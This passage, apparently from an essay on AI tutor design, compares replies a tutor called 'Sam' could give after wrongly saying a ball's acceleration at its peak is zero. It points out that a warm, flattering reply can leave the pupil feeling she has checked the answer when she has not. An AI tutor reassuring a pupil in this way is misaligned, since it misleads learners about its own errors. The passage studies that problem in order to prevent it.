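Suppose Sam has wrongly told Maya that the ball's acceleration at the top of its flight is zero. She asks, "Are you sure?" Sam's plainest reply, still wrong, would be "Yes, it's zero." Each version below adds one cue to that reply.

| Added cue | Sam's reply |
|---|---|
| Warmth | "Yes, it's zero. It's great that you asked!" |
| Doubt | "Yes, I think it's zero." |
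| Request to check | "Yes, it's zero. What would that make the ball do next?" |

The warm reply gives Maya no information about whether Sam is right. It may make her more willing to question Sam next time, but also more likely to feel that she has checked Sam's answer.

The doubtful reply is better only if Sam uses "I think" mainly when it is likely to be wrong. That reply also breaks the English standard on wording. The warm reply never uses "I", so it breaks only the standard on flattery.

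The request to check can expose a mistake that Sam hasn't detected, because it leads Maya to use what she knows, that the ball won't hang in the air, instead of relying on Sam's confidence. If Sam had given the right answer, the same question would have led her to say that the ball falls, which would have matched Sam's answer.

A checking question works only when the learner knows something that bears on the answer. It would not have helped the adults who had to name the deadliest man-eating animal. The model that made the mistake also writes the question, and it could easily write a worse one, such as "What else is zero when an object stops?" Teachers could write checking questions for common misconceptions in advance, and the tutor could use them whenever a pupil raises the topic.

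Sam should also leave out the "yes". Once Sam has repeated that the answer is zero, Maya may look for reasons it is true. Sam could instead say, "Let's test it. If the acceleration were zero, what would the ball do next?" This is just as friendly, and Maya doesn't have to take Sam's word for anything.
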